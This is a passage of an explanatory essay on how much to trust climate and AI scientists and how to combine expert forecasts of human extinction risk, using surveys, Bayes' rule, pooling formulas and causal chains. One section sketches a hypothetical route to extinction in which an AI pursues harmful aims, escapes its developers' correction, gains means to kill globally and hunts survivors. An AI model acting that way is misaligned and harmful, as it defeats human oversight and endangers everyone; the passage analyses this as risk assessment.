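Later experiments have given mixed results, and none of those described here repeated the original exactly. In *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions*, Vraga, Myers and colleagues (2018) showed 808 Americans a newspaper article by an invented scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, who warned about climate change, marijuana, flu or severe weather. They tested whether the subject of the warning alone would make him seem more liberal or conservative, and therefore more or less credible. It sometimes did. Liberals changed their view of his politics most when he warned about marijuana. The subject had less effect on how conservatives saw his politics, though it indirectly affected his credibility with them. Wilson always warned of a risk, so the experiment can't show how people would have judged him if he had denied one.

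Hicks and Lobato repeated a different experiment, in which a scientist reported whether a chemical was harmful and sometimes disclosed their values. They found no evidence that people put more trust in scientists who held the same values as they did, but some evidence that the conclusion affected trust. That could happen if most people, whatever their values, prefer the same kind of finding. *The (im-)moral scientist?* summarises other research in which people found a hypothesis less credible the more morally offensive they thought it was.

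*The Gateway Belief Model* reports an experiment with 6,301 Americans that tested the effect of telling people about a scientific consensus. The results supported a chain in which people who learn of a consensus raise their estimate of how many scientists agree, then change their own attitudes, which predict their support for public action. Such messages would have little effect if people dismissed every expert whose conclusion they disliked. People may reject one scientist in a questionnaire and still respond to the agreement of a whole field.

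### Trust in climate scientists and AI scientists

Americans trust AI scientists less than climate scientists, but the difference has little to do with party politics. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a national panel about climate scientists in November 2023 and about "scientists working on artificial intelligence" in February 2024. The table gives the share who agreed with each statement, from the center's *ASK Trust in Science Surveys 2023* (2024).

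| Statement | Climate scientists | AI scientists |
|---|---|---|
| They are competent | 62% | 49% |
| They are trustworthy | 54% | 28% |
| They share my values | 38% | 15% |
| They give the public unbiased conclusions | 47% | 23% |
| Their science creates unintended consequences | 40% | 59% |

Much of the difference in trust between AI scientists and climate scientists comes from people without a firm opinion. The share who neither agreed nor disagreed that the scientists were trustworthy was 45% for AI scientists and 27% for climate scientists. The share who said they were not trustworthy differed less, at 27% for AI scientists and 19% for climate scientists.

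Half the panel answered these questions about climate scientists and the other half about AI scientists, so the table can't show how many people trusted one group and not the other. In February 2024, however, all 1,555 respondents also said how much they trusted each group to act in the best interest of people like them. For climate scientists, 39% said "a lot" or "a great deal", compared with 12% for AI scientists. Even if everyone in the 12% also trusted climate scientists that much, at least 27% of respondents trusted climate scientists that much and AI scientists less, so this kind of selective trust is common.

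*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) combined 13 such questions into a five-point scale and added a survey from February 2025. Overall opinion of AI scientists had not changed significantly in a year. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, but by 2025 they rated AI scientists only 0.28 points higher. Political ideology explained 31% of the variation in opinions of climate scientists and 2% for AI scientists. So party loyalty can't explain much of the low trust in AI scientists, although people may have other motives, such as fear for their jobs. The surveys ended before the AI incidents of 2026, and opinion may have become more partisan since.

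None of these questions measured whether people believed the scientists' risk estimates. Climate scientists mostly study a danger that other people cause, while many AI scientists build the technology they warn about. Someone who believes the warnings may therefore call AI scientists untrustworthy for continuing to build it. Ratings on unintended consequences showed one of the largest gaps between the two groups on the Annenberg scale. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 69.5% of Americans expect AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes. People who give AI scientists low marks may be more worried about AI than those who give them high marks.

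The gap in trust between climate scientists and scientists in general is much smaller. Ghasemi, Cologna and colleagues (2025), in *Gaps in public trust between scientists and climate scientists*, analysed answers from 69,534 people in 68 countries. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.50 for climate scientists and 3.62 for scientists in general, a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation. Climate scientists scored lower in 43 countries and higher in six, including China, with no significant difference in the other 19. The gap was larger on average among people on the political right, but in 16 countries right-wing views were more strongly associated with trust in climate scientists than with trust in scientists generally.

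Ghasemi and colleagues warn that the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Participants rated scientists in general on 12 questions about qualities such as expertise, honesty and openness, but rated their trust in climate scientists with a single question. They rated that trust lower than the expertise and honesty of scientists in general, but higher than those scientists' openness to feedback, so a different mix of qualities in the 12 questions might have changed the gap. The researchers also didn't ask about AI scientists or any estimate of risk.

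### When agreement looks suspicious

A person who doubts a field's honesty may find near-unanimity less convincing than a little dissent. *Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) explains this by proposing that people use a consensus to learn about the scientists as well as the climate. Skilled scientists who follow the evidence will tend to agree when it is clear, but biased scientists will also agree if they all favour the same answer whatever the evidence. An observer who sees near-unanimity should therefore think both skill and shared bias more likely, relative to the possibility that the scientists don't know.

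Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that humans are causing global warming. If the claim is true and climate scientists are honest, she thinks a survey has a 30% chance of finding 97% agreement and a 20% chance of finding 99%. If the claim is false and they are honest, she puts those chances at 0.3% and 0.2%. If they are biased, she puts them at 10% and 60%, whether or not the claim is true. By Bayes' rule, what she concludes from the survey depends heavily on how likely she thought bias was at the start.

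| Suspicion of bias at the start | Survey result | Credence in the claim afterwards | Suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% agree | 97% | 3% |
| 5% | 99% agree | 87% | 24% |
| 50% | 97% agree | 80% | 40% |
| 50% | 99% agree | 57% | 86% |

With these numbers, 99% agreement persuades her less than slightly weaker agreement would, because it makes her suspect bias. But neither level of agreement lowers her confidence in the claim below her original 50%, because honest scientists would agree more readily if the claim were true, and biased ones would agree equally readily either way. Her suspicion can justify mostly ignoring the agreement. To count it as evidence against the claim, she would have to believe that scientists agree more readily when the claim is false, perhaps because they then have something to hide.

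Orchinik and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 2,545 Americans. The 847 in the control group imagined five levels of agreement among climate scientists: 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% and 99%. At each level, they rated their belief in human-caused climate change from 0 to 100, and also rated the skill and bias of the scientists on both sides. On average, belief rose by 0.24 points for each extra percentage point of agreement. As agreement rose, people also rated the scientists who accepted climate change as more skilled and more biased, as the theory predicts.

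However, responses varied widely. When agreement rose from 97% to 99%, 54% of participants lowered their belief. Across the whole range, 26% believed the claim less, on average, as agreement rose. Suspicion of bias alone doesn't easily explain this, since an evenly split field should give the claim little support. Some may have thought that scientists were hiding something, and others may have answered carelessly after seeing the same questions five times. Changes in how people rated the scientists explained only about 12% of the variation in how their belief changed, compared with 7% for demographic traits and prior trust in university scientists.

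Changes in how people saw the scientists accounted for 45% of the effect of agreement on belief in the main sample, but 40% and 9% in two further samples. Of these judgements, perceived skill mattered most in all three samples. The participants were all American, and people may react to a real announcement differently from how they answer questions about imagined levels of agreement. Orchinik and colleagues also cite research across 63 countries in which messages about consensus worked on liberals but not on other groups.

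### Suspicion or motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether it supports what one wants to believe. It can look much like the reasonable suspicion just described, and the experiment by Kahan and his co-authors can't fully separate the two. Suppose a man is 90% sure that a risk is low. He thinks a stranger with a good CV is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and that skilled experts are right 90% of the time and unskilled ones half the time. If the stranger says the risk is low, the man's confidence that the stranger is skilled should rise from 50% to 62%. If the stranger says it is high, it should fall to 26%. Even without any bias, then, his confidence in the stranger's skill should differ by 36 points depending on the stranger's conclusion.

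But the same calculation also requires him to raise his credence in a high risk from 10% to about 21% after hearing the stranger call the risk high, even though he now thinks less of the stranger. If he stays at 10% and says that the warning only proves the stranger incompetent, he has used his prior opinion to dismiss the evidence altogether. Kahan's participants judged the authors' expertise, so we can't tell from their answers whether they made this mistake.

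Researchers could test for motivated reasoning by comparing issues on which people are equally sure of the answer but have different amounts at stake. Suppose people are 90% sure of a fact about rocks that doesn't matter to them, and 90% sure that guns make them safer. If they are reasoning well, their opinion of a geologist who disagrees and a criminologist who disagrees should fall by similar amounts. A much larger drop for the criminologist would suggest that they were protecting an opinion they cared about. Researchers should also ask people how honest they think a field is before revealing what it concluded, because people who dislike the conclusion may then decide that the scientists are biased.

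Reasonable suspicion also has to be consistent. A person who dismisses climate scientists for agreeing too much and AI researchers for not agreeing enough needs to explain why the two fields should be judged by different standards.

Orchinik and colleagues provide some evidence that people respond to information about competence. They gave one group a paragraph on the long history of climate science that did not directly say how likely human-caused climate change was. It raised the group's belief in human-caused climate change by about 2.4 points out of 100, and its rating of the skill of scientists who accept climate change by about 2.1. A different paragraph, on how scientific institutions limit bias, hardly changed how biased people thought the scientists were. These effects are small. People who distrust the scientists in a field may need better evidence of their honesty than the scientists'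 own account of their rules.

### The reversal test

*Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* argues that ordinary people can judge which scientists are trustworthy, but that partisan social circles, irresponsible media and the habit of fitting beliefs about risks to one's values make many Americans less inclined to do so. Readers can check themselves for this habit by asking, "Would I trust this group if it reported the opposite?"

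A reader who dismisses the AI Impacts surveys because most of the invited researchers didn't reply can test that objection by imagining that the surveys had the same response rate but found a median extinction risk of 0.001%. If she would have quoted that result to reassure a worried friend, the response rate probably isn't her real objection. Scott Alexander could ask whether he would have found the superforecasters' arguments so poor if they had led to an estimate of 33%. Someone who trusts the IPCC could ask what she would say if it announced that most of the warming was natural.

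A changed answer is a warning sign of bias, but not proof. If a bathroom scale reads 400 kilograms when you step on it, you doubt the scale because you already know roughly what you weigh. Similarly, if the IPCC suddenly reversed itself, she would be right to wonder what had gone wrong there, given the physical evidence for human-caused warming. A speaker's interests can also bear differently on the opposite claim, as when an AI company calls its product safe instead of dangerous.

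How much her answer may reasonably change depends on how sure she already was. In the example of the stranger, a man who had started with even odds about the risk would have had no reason to rate the stranger differently for calling it high rather than low. So a reader who says she has no opinion about AI and merely follows the experts should give the same answer in both cases, unless the experts' interests or other evidence about them would be different. If her answer changes only because she already thinks extinction from AI very unlikely, she is relying on her own judgement of the risk and has to defend that judgement.

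## How can estimates for AI and climate be weighed together?

A reader who has decided how far to trust each group of experts still has to turn their numbers into one figure per hazard. If she wants to compare the risk of human extinction by 2100 from AI with the risk from climate change, she can start from existing forecasts for AI, but she mostly has to build the climate estimate herself.

### Matching the questions

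Two figures are estimates of the same risk only if they cover the same outcome and period and rest on the same assumptions about what people will do. The 5% median from the AI Impacts survey covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and the question's general wording sets no date. The superforecasters' 0.38% covers only extinction by 2100. Averaging the two figures gives 2.7%, which isn't the probability of any specific outcome.

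She could try to convert the 5% into a probability of extinction by 2100. If respondents assigned a fifth of it to extinction rather than disempowerment, and nine tenths of that extinction risk falls before 2100, the result is 0.9%. If the fractions are four fifths and one half, it is 2%. Nobody asked respondents for these fractions, so the 5% is more useful as a ceiling. A person who gives 5% to extinction or disempowerment at any date can't consistently give more than 5% to extinction by 2100.

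Forecasters who agree about a risk can still report different estimates if they make different assumptions about policy. Suppose two forecasters both think that the risk from AI is 4% without new safeguards and 1% with them, and that governments are as likely as not to adopt the safeguards. One reports the risk without safeguards, 4%, and the other reports the overall risk, 2.5%.

The climate figures aren't estimates of extinction by 2100 either. John Halstead's 1 in 100,000 for direct extinction covers all time, and Benjamin Hilton's 1 in 10,000 for indirect risk includes disasters that leave survivors. Their figures for extinction by 2100 should therefore be no higher than these. She can use 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%, as a fairly generous starting figure for climate change.

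### Two ways to average

The tournament's AI specialists and superforecasters did answer the same question, with medians of 3% and 0.38%. The arithmetic mean, or linear pool, is 1.7%. The other common method takes the geometric mean of the odds:

pooled odds = √(odds₁ × odds₂), where odds = p / (1 − p).

The two groups' odds are about 0.0309 and 0.0038, so the pooled odds are 0.0109, or a probability of about 1.1%. This logarithmic pool is the log-odds rule described earlier with a weight of 0.5, but it combines the estimates of two groups of forecasters instead of those of a reader and an expert.

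*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on combining forecasts, illustrates the advantage of the geometric method with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, gives it a probability of 0.04% and divides the rest equally between the other two. Another expert does the same for the second bed. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, but the arithmetic mean gives that bed only 50%. The geometric method gives it about 95%, because one expert's very low probability lowers a geometric mean much more than an arithmetic mean.

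The geometric method can also give too much weight to extreme estimates. Suppose one guide says a mushroom has a 50% chance of being deadly, and another says one in a billion. The geometric method puts the risk at about 0.003%, but nobody should eat that mushroom without knowing which guide is right. If each guide is equally likely to be right, the chance of death is the arithmetic mean, 25%. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic method for a similar case, in which one expert says 10%, another says 1%, and the listener can't tell which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, and the geometric method gives 3.2%.

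The choice between the arithmetic and geometric means would matter a great deal if the superforecasters had said 0.0038% instead of 0.38%. The arithmetic mean would fall only from 1.7% to 1.5%, while the geometric mean would fall tenfold, to 0.11%. Such a large fall makes sense if the lower figure reflects real knowledge, but not if people can't tell 0.38% from 0.0038%.

According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, logarithmic pooling typically beats linear pooling on real-world data. But researchers can only test this on questions whose answers they know, so they can't test it on extinction. The two groups in the tournament had also spent months exchanging arguments and still read the evidence differently, rather like the two guides. This weakly favours the arithmetic mean of 1.7%. But the choice of method changes the result by a factor of only 1.6, while the groups' estimates differ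 by a factor of eight.

### Forecasters who share evidence

Both kinds of average always fall within the range of the forecasts, but the right answer is sometimes outside it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Two people each see one toss land heads, so each gives a two-thirds chance that the next toss will be heads. If they saw the same toss, the right combined answer is also two thirds. If they saw different tosses, the right answer is three quarters, because together they have seen two heads.

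When forecasters have separate evidence, their forecasts together justify a more extreme estimate than any of them gives. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) describes how the best way to combine forecasts shifts gradually from averaging, when forecasters share all their information, to something more like voting, when they share none.

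Making a combined forecast "more extreme" means moving it further from the probability the forecasters started with, and for extinction nobody knows what that was. Suppose both groups started at 0.1%, and entirely separate evidence then moved one to 3% and the other to 0.38%. Adding the two changes in log-odds gives about 10%. If both started at 10% instead, the same forecasts reflect evidence that the risk is lower, and adding the changes gives about 0.1%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) argues that any method of combining forecasts should account for the starting probability. It also finds that the more information forecasters share, the less their combined forecast should be pushed towards the extremes. The tournament's participants read one another's arguments for months, which is a good reason to stay with an average.

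Even then, she may take on more than the experts' evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, imagine that you see 70 heads in 100 tosses of a coin while a colleague sees 30 heads in a different 100. If you both began with the same opinion, geometrically pooling your beliefs about the coin's bias has the same effect as seeing 50 heads in 100 tosses. The proportion is right, but you are less sure of it than 200 tosses should make you. If you began with different opinions, the pool mixes those in too. So a reader can't use averaging to get the AI specialists' knowledge without also getting any pessimism they started with.

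Forecasters who make the same mistakes also count for less than their number. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller set of independent ones. In the simplest case, n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have the same correlation, ρ. Their average is then as precise as that of

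n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is ever worth more than two.

The weight she should give each group depends on how correlated its members' errors are. About 30 experts answered the tournament's main AI questions, against nearly 90 superforecasters. If she counted every person equally, the superforecasters would get three quarters of the weight and the arithmetic mean would fall to about 1.0%. But if errors within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the experts provide as much information as 1.9 independent forecasters and the superforecasters as much as 2.0, so giving the two groups equal weight is about right. Nobody has measured that correlation for extinction forecasts, but it is unlikely to be near zero, since the members of each group share training, reading and habits of thought.

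### A chain for climate change

No comparable pair of forecasts exists for climate change, so she has to estimate each step that would lead from emissions to extinction. The probabilities in this table are invented to show the method. Each one is the chance that a step happens if all the steps above it have happened.

| Link | Probability | Who knows most about it |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions stay high for most of the century | 30% | Energy economists and political scientists |
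| They warm the planet by at least 4°C by 2100 | 30% | Climate scientists |
| Harvests fail repeatedly in several major regions | 40% | Crop scientists and economists, using climate scientists' forecasts |
| Governments and trade collapse worldwide | 5% | Historians, political scientists and security scholars |
| Everyone dies | 1% | Nobody from experience; biologists and food specialists know parts of it |

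Multiplying the five probabilities gives about 1 in 56,000. A full estimate would add similar chains for other amounts of warming and other kinds of damage, and allow for routes that nobody has thought of.

Climate scientists have the most authority on the second link and a good deal on the third. If they and the economists convinced her that the first three links were certain, her estimate of the extinction risk would rise to 1 in 2,000. If instead she kept her first three probabilities, but a historian persuaded her that such harvest failures had a 50% chance of causing collapse, and that collapse had a 10% chance of killing everyone, her estimate would rise a hundredfold, to 0.18%. So she could defer completely to climate scientists about warming and still have most of her uncertainty about extinction.

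Natural scientists know part of the last step, such as whether any land would stay cool enough to live on and grow food, but they don't know whether countries short of food would fight over that land.

### A chain for AI

Here is a similar chain for one route to extinction from AI, losing control of a very capable system. The 90% comes from Josh Rosenberg's project, where both the worried participants and the sceptics gave that probability to AI outperforming people at nearly all important mental work by 2100. The other numbers are again invented.

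| Link | Probability | Who knows most about it |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people at nearly all important mental work by 2100 | 90% | Machine-learning researchers, with economists on investment |
| An AI pursues harmful aims and its developers fail to correct it | 20% | Machine-learning and safety researchers, with people who study how companies handle danger |
| It gains the means to kill on a global scale, despite resistance | 10% | Specialists in computer security, weapons, biology and military affairs |
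| Everyone dies, and people are not merely subdued or reduced in number | 50% | Nobody from experience; virologists and others know parts of it |

The result is 0.9%. Someone who deliberately used AI to make a pathogen would need a separate chain, with a different second step.

Machine-learning expertise covers the first link and much of the second, but little if any of the third. A machine-learning researcher can say how well an AI finds flaws in software, but a power-grid specialist knows better what would happen after the AI broke into a grid. If the third link had a probability of 1%, the result would be 0.09%, and if it had a probability of 50%, the result would be 4.5%. Two people could therefore accept everything machine-learning researchers say about the first two links and still reach estimates that differ fiftyfold, a larger gap than the one between the AI specialists and the superforecasters.

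She can also check her reasoning by comparing the two chains. In these examples, survivors are almost certain after a climate collapse, but an AI disaster that has gone equally far kills everyone half the time. That difference alone makes AI 50 times as dangerous. It might be justified because an AI, unlike a drought, might hunt for survivors. But if she argues that people are very hard to wipe out when she discusses the climate, she needs a reason like this to drop that argument for AI. The same historians and food specialists could help her with both chains.

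### Fitting the parts to the total

Her estimates for separate risks also have to fit within her estimate for extinction from all causes. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other natural causes add up to 0.47%, and their median for all causes was 1%, which leaves about 0.5 percentage points for everything else, including climate change. If she adopts these figures and then gives climate change 2%, the separate risks exceed the 1% total, so she would have to raise the total or lower her separate estimates. This check is approximate, because medians needn't add up exactly even when each forecaster's own numbers do. Toby Ord left much more room for other risks, giving 1 in 30 to unforeseen human-made dangers.

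Hazards also interact. Suppose the risk of extinction from nuclear war would be 0.1% without further warming, and warming makes such a war 10% more likely. That adds 0.01 percentage points, the same as Hilton's whole figure for indirect climate risk. If she trusts the tournament's nuclear specialists, who put the risk of nuclear extinction at 0.55%, the same 10% increase adds 0.055 percentage points. Her estimate of nuclear risk therefore affects how much risk she should attribute to climate change. But the specialists' estimate may already include the effect of warming, in which case adding it again would count the same risk twice.

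*Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, the script of a talk to effective altruists, argues that tracing each risk separately misses much of the danger. It describes a deadly pandemic that spreads through international trade. Governments cut transport to stop it when climate change has already made harvests poor, and the resulting famines destroy a world that could have survived either problem alone. The speaker compares the hazard to a peanut, which kills only someone who is both allergic and exposed to it. Warming may work more like the allergy, by leaving people less able to withstand other disasters.

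Suppose such a combined disaster has a 0.02% chance. Preventing either the pandemic or the warming would remove all of that risk. If she lists 0.02% under each hazard and adds them, she gets 0.04%, twice the true figure. She should count the disaster once in the total, but she can credit the full 0.02% to either hazard when deciding what to prevent.

The talk criticises Halstead for considering only direct risks and the first step of indirect ones. That is a fair objection to any chain that stops there, including the ones above, but she can't tell from it how much risk to add. Connections between countries can also prevent disasters, as when trade brings food to a region whose harvest has failed. The speaker, who studies proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, admits that complexity isn't always a reason for caution, since using the technology and not using it could both be dangerous.

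### Changing the weights

The table shows how much her answer depends on whom she trusts. It pools the tournament's two figures for extinction from AI by 2100, giving different weights to the AI specialists and the remaining weight to the superforecasters.

| Weight on AI specialists | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38% | 0.38% |
| 0.25 | 1.0% | 0.64% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 1.1% |
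| 0.75 | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.0% |

The two groups did about equally well overall in the tournament's accuracy check, which supports weights near the middle. Other evidence is weaker. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. Predicting others well may be a sign of good judgement, or it may only mean that people with typical opinions find it easier to guess what others think. On the other side, a commenter on the institute's announcement listed forecasters with outstanding records who put the risk from AI above the typical superforecaster's figure, but he admitted that there were very few of them and that he might have noticed them because he agreed with them.

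With the arithmetic mean, the risk exceeds 1% once the specialists' weight passes 0.24, but with the geometric mean their weight has to reach 0.47. Because the result depends on these choices, she shouldn't base a firm conclusion on the 1% threshold.

The ranking of the two risks is more robust. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI is 38 times the 0.01% she took for climate change, and nearly four times the highest figure Halstead could easily reach for indirect climate risk, 1 in 1,000. Including her own opinion needn't change this. If she starts at 0.1% for AI and gives the pooled 1.1% a weight of 0.5 in log-odds, she ends at about 0.33%, still well above the climate estimates.

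The ranking holds up when the weights change, but the weights only cover disagreements among people who have given an estimate, and other things could reverse the ranking. If asking for odds instead of percentages would lower the AI forecasters' answers a hundredfold, their pooled estimate would be between 0.01% and 0.02%, about the same as Hilton's figure for the climate. And if the first survey to ask climate scientists for an estimate found a median of 1%, she would have to ask whether to believe them over Halstead and Hilton.

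### The cost of being wrong

A probability doesn't by itself tell anyone when to treat a claim as true. That also depends on what happens if they are mistaken. If F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed danger, a person should act on a warning when its probability is higher than

F / (F + M).

Suppose scientists are studying whether a chemical causes cancer. A parent thinks missing a real danger would be nine times as bad as a needless ban, so she wants a ban if the probability is above 10%. A factory owner considers the two mistakes equally bad, so he wants a ban only if the probability is above 50%. They can agree completely about the evidence and still want different decisions.

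Philosophers call this problem inductive risk. Scientists face it too, because evidence is never conclusive and they have to decide how much is enough before they announce a result. If they tell the factory owner only that the chemical is dangerous, he doesn't know whether they were 15% or 99% sure, and they may have used the parent's standard rather than his. In *Epistemic risk paternalism* (2019), the philosopher Stephen John discusses scientists who settle such questions by values their audience doesn't share.

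In *From Social Values to P-Values*, a paper about the politics of climate denial, John (2016) argues that a person's political commitments can give her good reasons not to defer to experts, because of inductive risk. A factory owner, for example, may believe that the scientists are honest and competent and still not defer to them, because they might have accepted the claim on less evidence than he would require.

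But John argues that nobody can use this reason against the IPCC, because it sets such high standards for what it asserts. If scientists waited until they were at least 95% sure before announcing that a chemical was dangerous, both the parent and the owner could accept the announcement. Elabbar's *Varying evidential standards as a matter of justice* describes two advantages John sees in this policy. Countries with opposed interests, such as oil exporters and low-lying islands, can accept the same findings. Officials can also use a finding for a new purpose without checking how much evidence the scientists required.

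John's argument rules out only this one excuse for ignoring the IPCC. Someone who thought the panel was dishonest would need a different answer. The argument also applies only to what the panel asserts, and the IPCC has not asserted that warming will cause extinction.

The drawback of high standards is that a panel that waits for strong evidence says less. Elabbar recalls that in 1990 the IPCC declined to attribute most of the observed warming to greenhouse gases, and expected that it might take a decade or more to detect the effect reliably. The IPCC wasn't saying that the warming was natural, so a government that felt reassured would have misread it.

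This harms poorer countries more. Elabbar cites a review of 854 heatwave study sites, of which 584 were in North America, one was in South America and none were in Africa. If the IPCC demands the same strong evidence everywhere, it will report many findings about well-studied places and few about neglected ones, even if people in the neglected places are in more danger. He concludes that justice sometimes requires the panel to accept weaker evidence. That would help people in those places, but it would weaken John's reason for deferring unless the panel clearly marked which findings rested on the lower standard.

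AI researchers avoid part of the problem when they give a probability, such as 5%, because each reader can then apply her own threshold. The 2023 statement that called the risk a global priority doesn't allow this, because its signatories may have had very different thresholds. A reader who weighs the costs differently can refuse to adopt the signatories' judgement, and on John's general argument she could be right to, but this gives her no reason to lower the probability itself. For example, the expense of regulation can be a reason to oppose it, but it isn't evidence that the risk is below 5%.

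### From probabilities to spending

A hazard can be worth preventing even if it doesn't threaten everyone. Suppose warming has a 5% chance of killing 100 million people this century and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive today. The first risk amounts to five million deaths on average, and the second to 800,000. With these numbers, most of the reason to limit warming would remain even if the risk of extinction were zero. Warming would also damage incomes, homes and wildlife.

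The same calculation for AI gives about 30 million deaths at the superforecasters' 0.38%, so AI looks worse on this measure. But whether the next billion dollars should go to AI depends on how much good the money would do. If nobody knows which safety research will work, another billion might lower the chance of extinction from AI by only one in a million, which would save 8,000 lives on average. If spending the same money on heat warnings and hardier crops would save 10,000, climate would be the better use of it, even though extinction from climate change is far less likely.

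These figures are invented, and a promising new safety technique or a different view of whose lives count could easily reverse the result. The calculation includes only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. Someone who gives those generations much weight would spend the money on reducing AI risk, even if they accepted the same probabilities.
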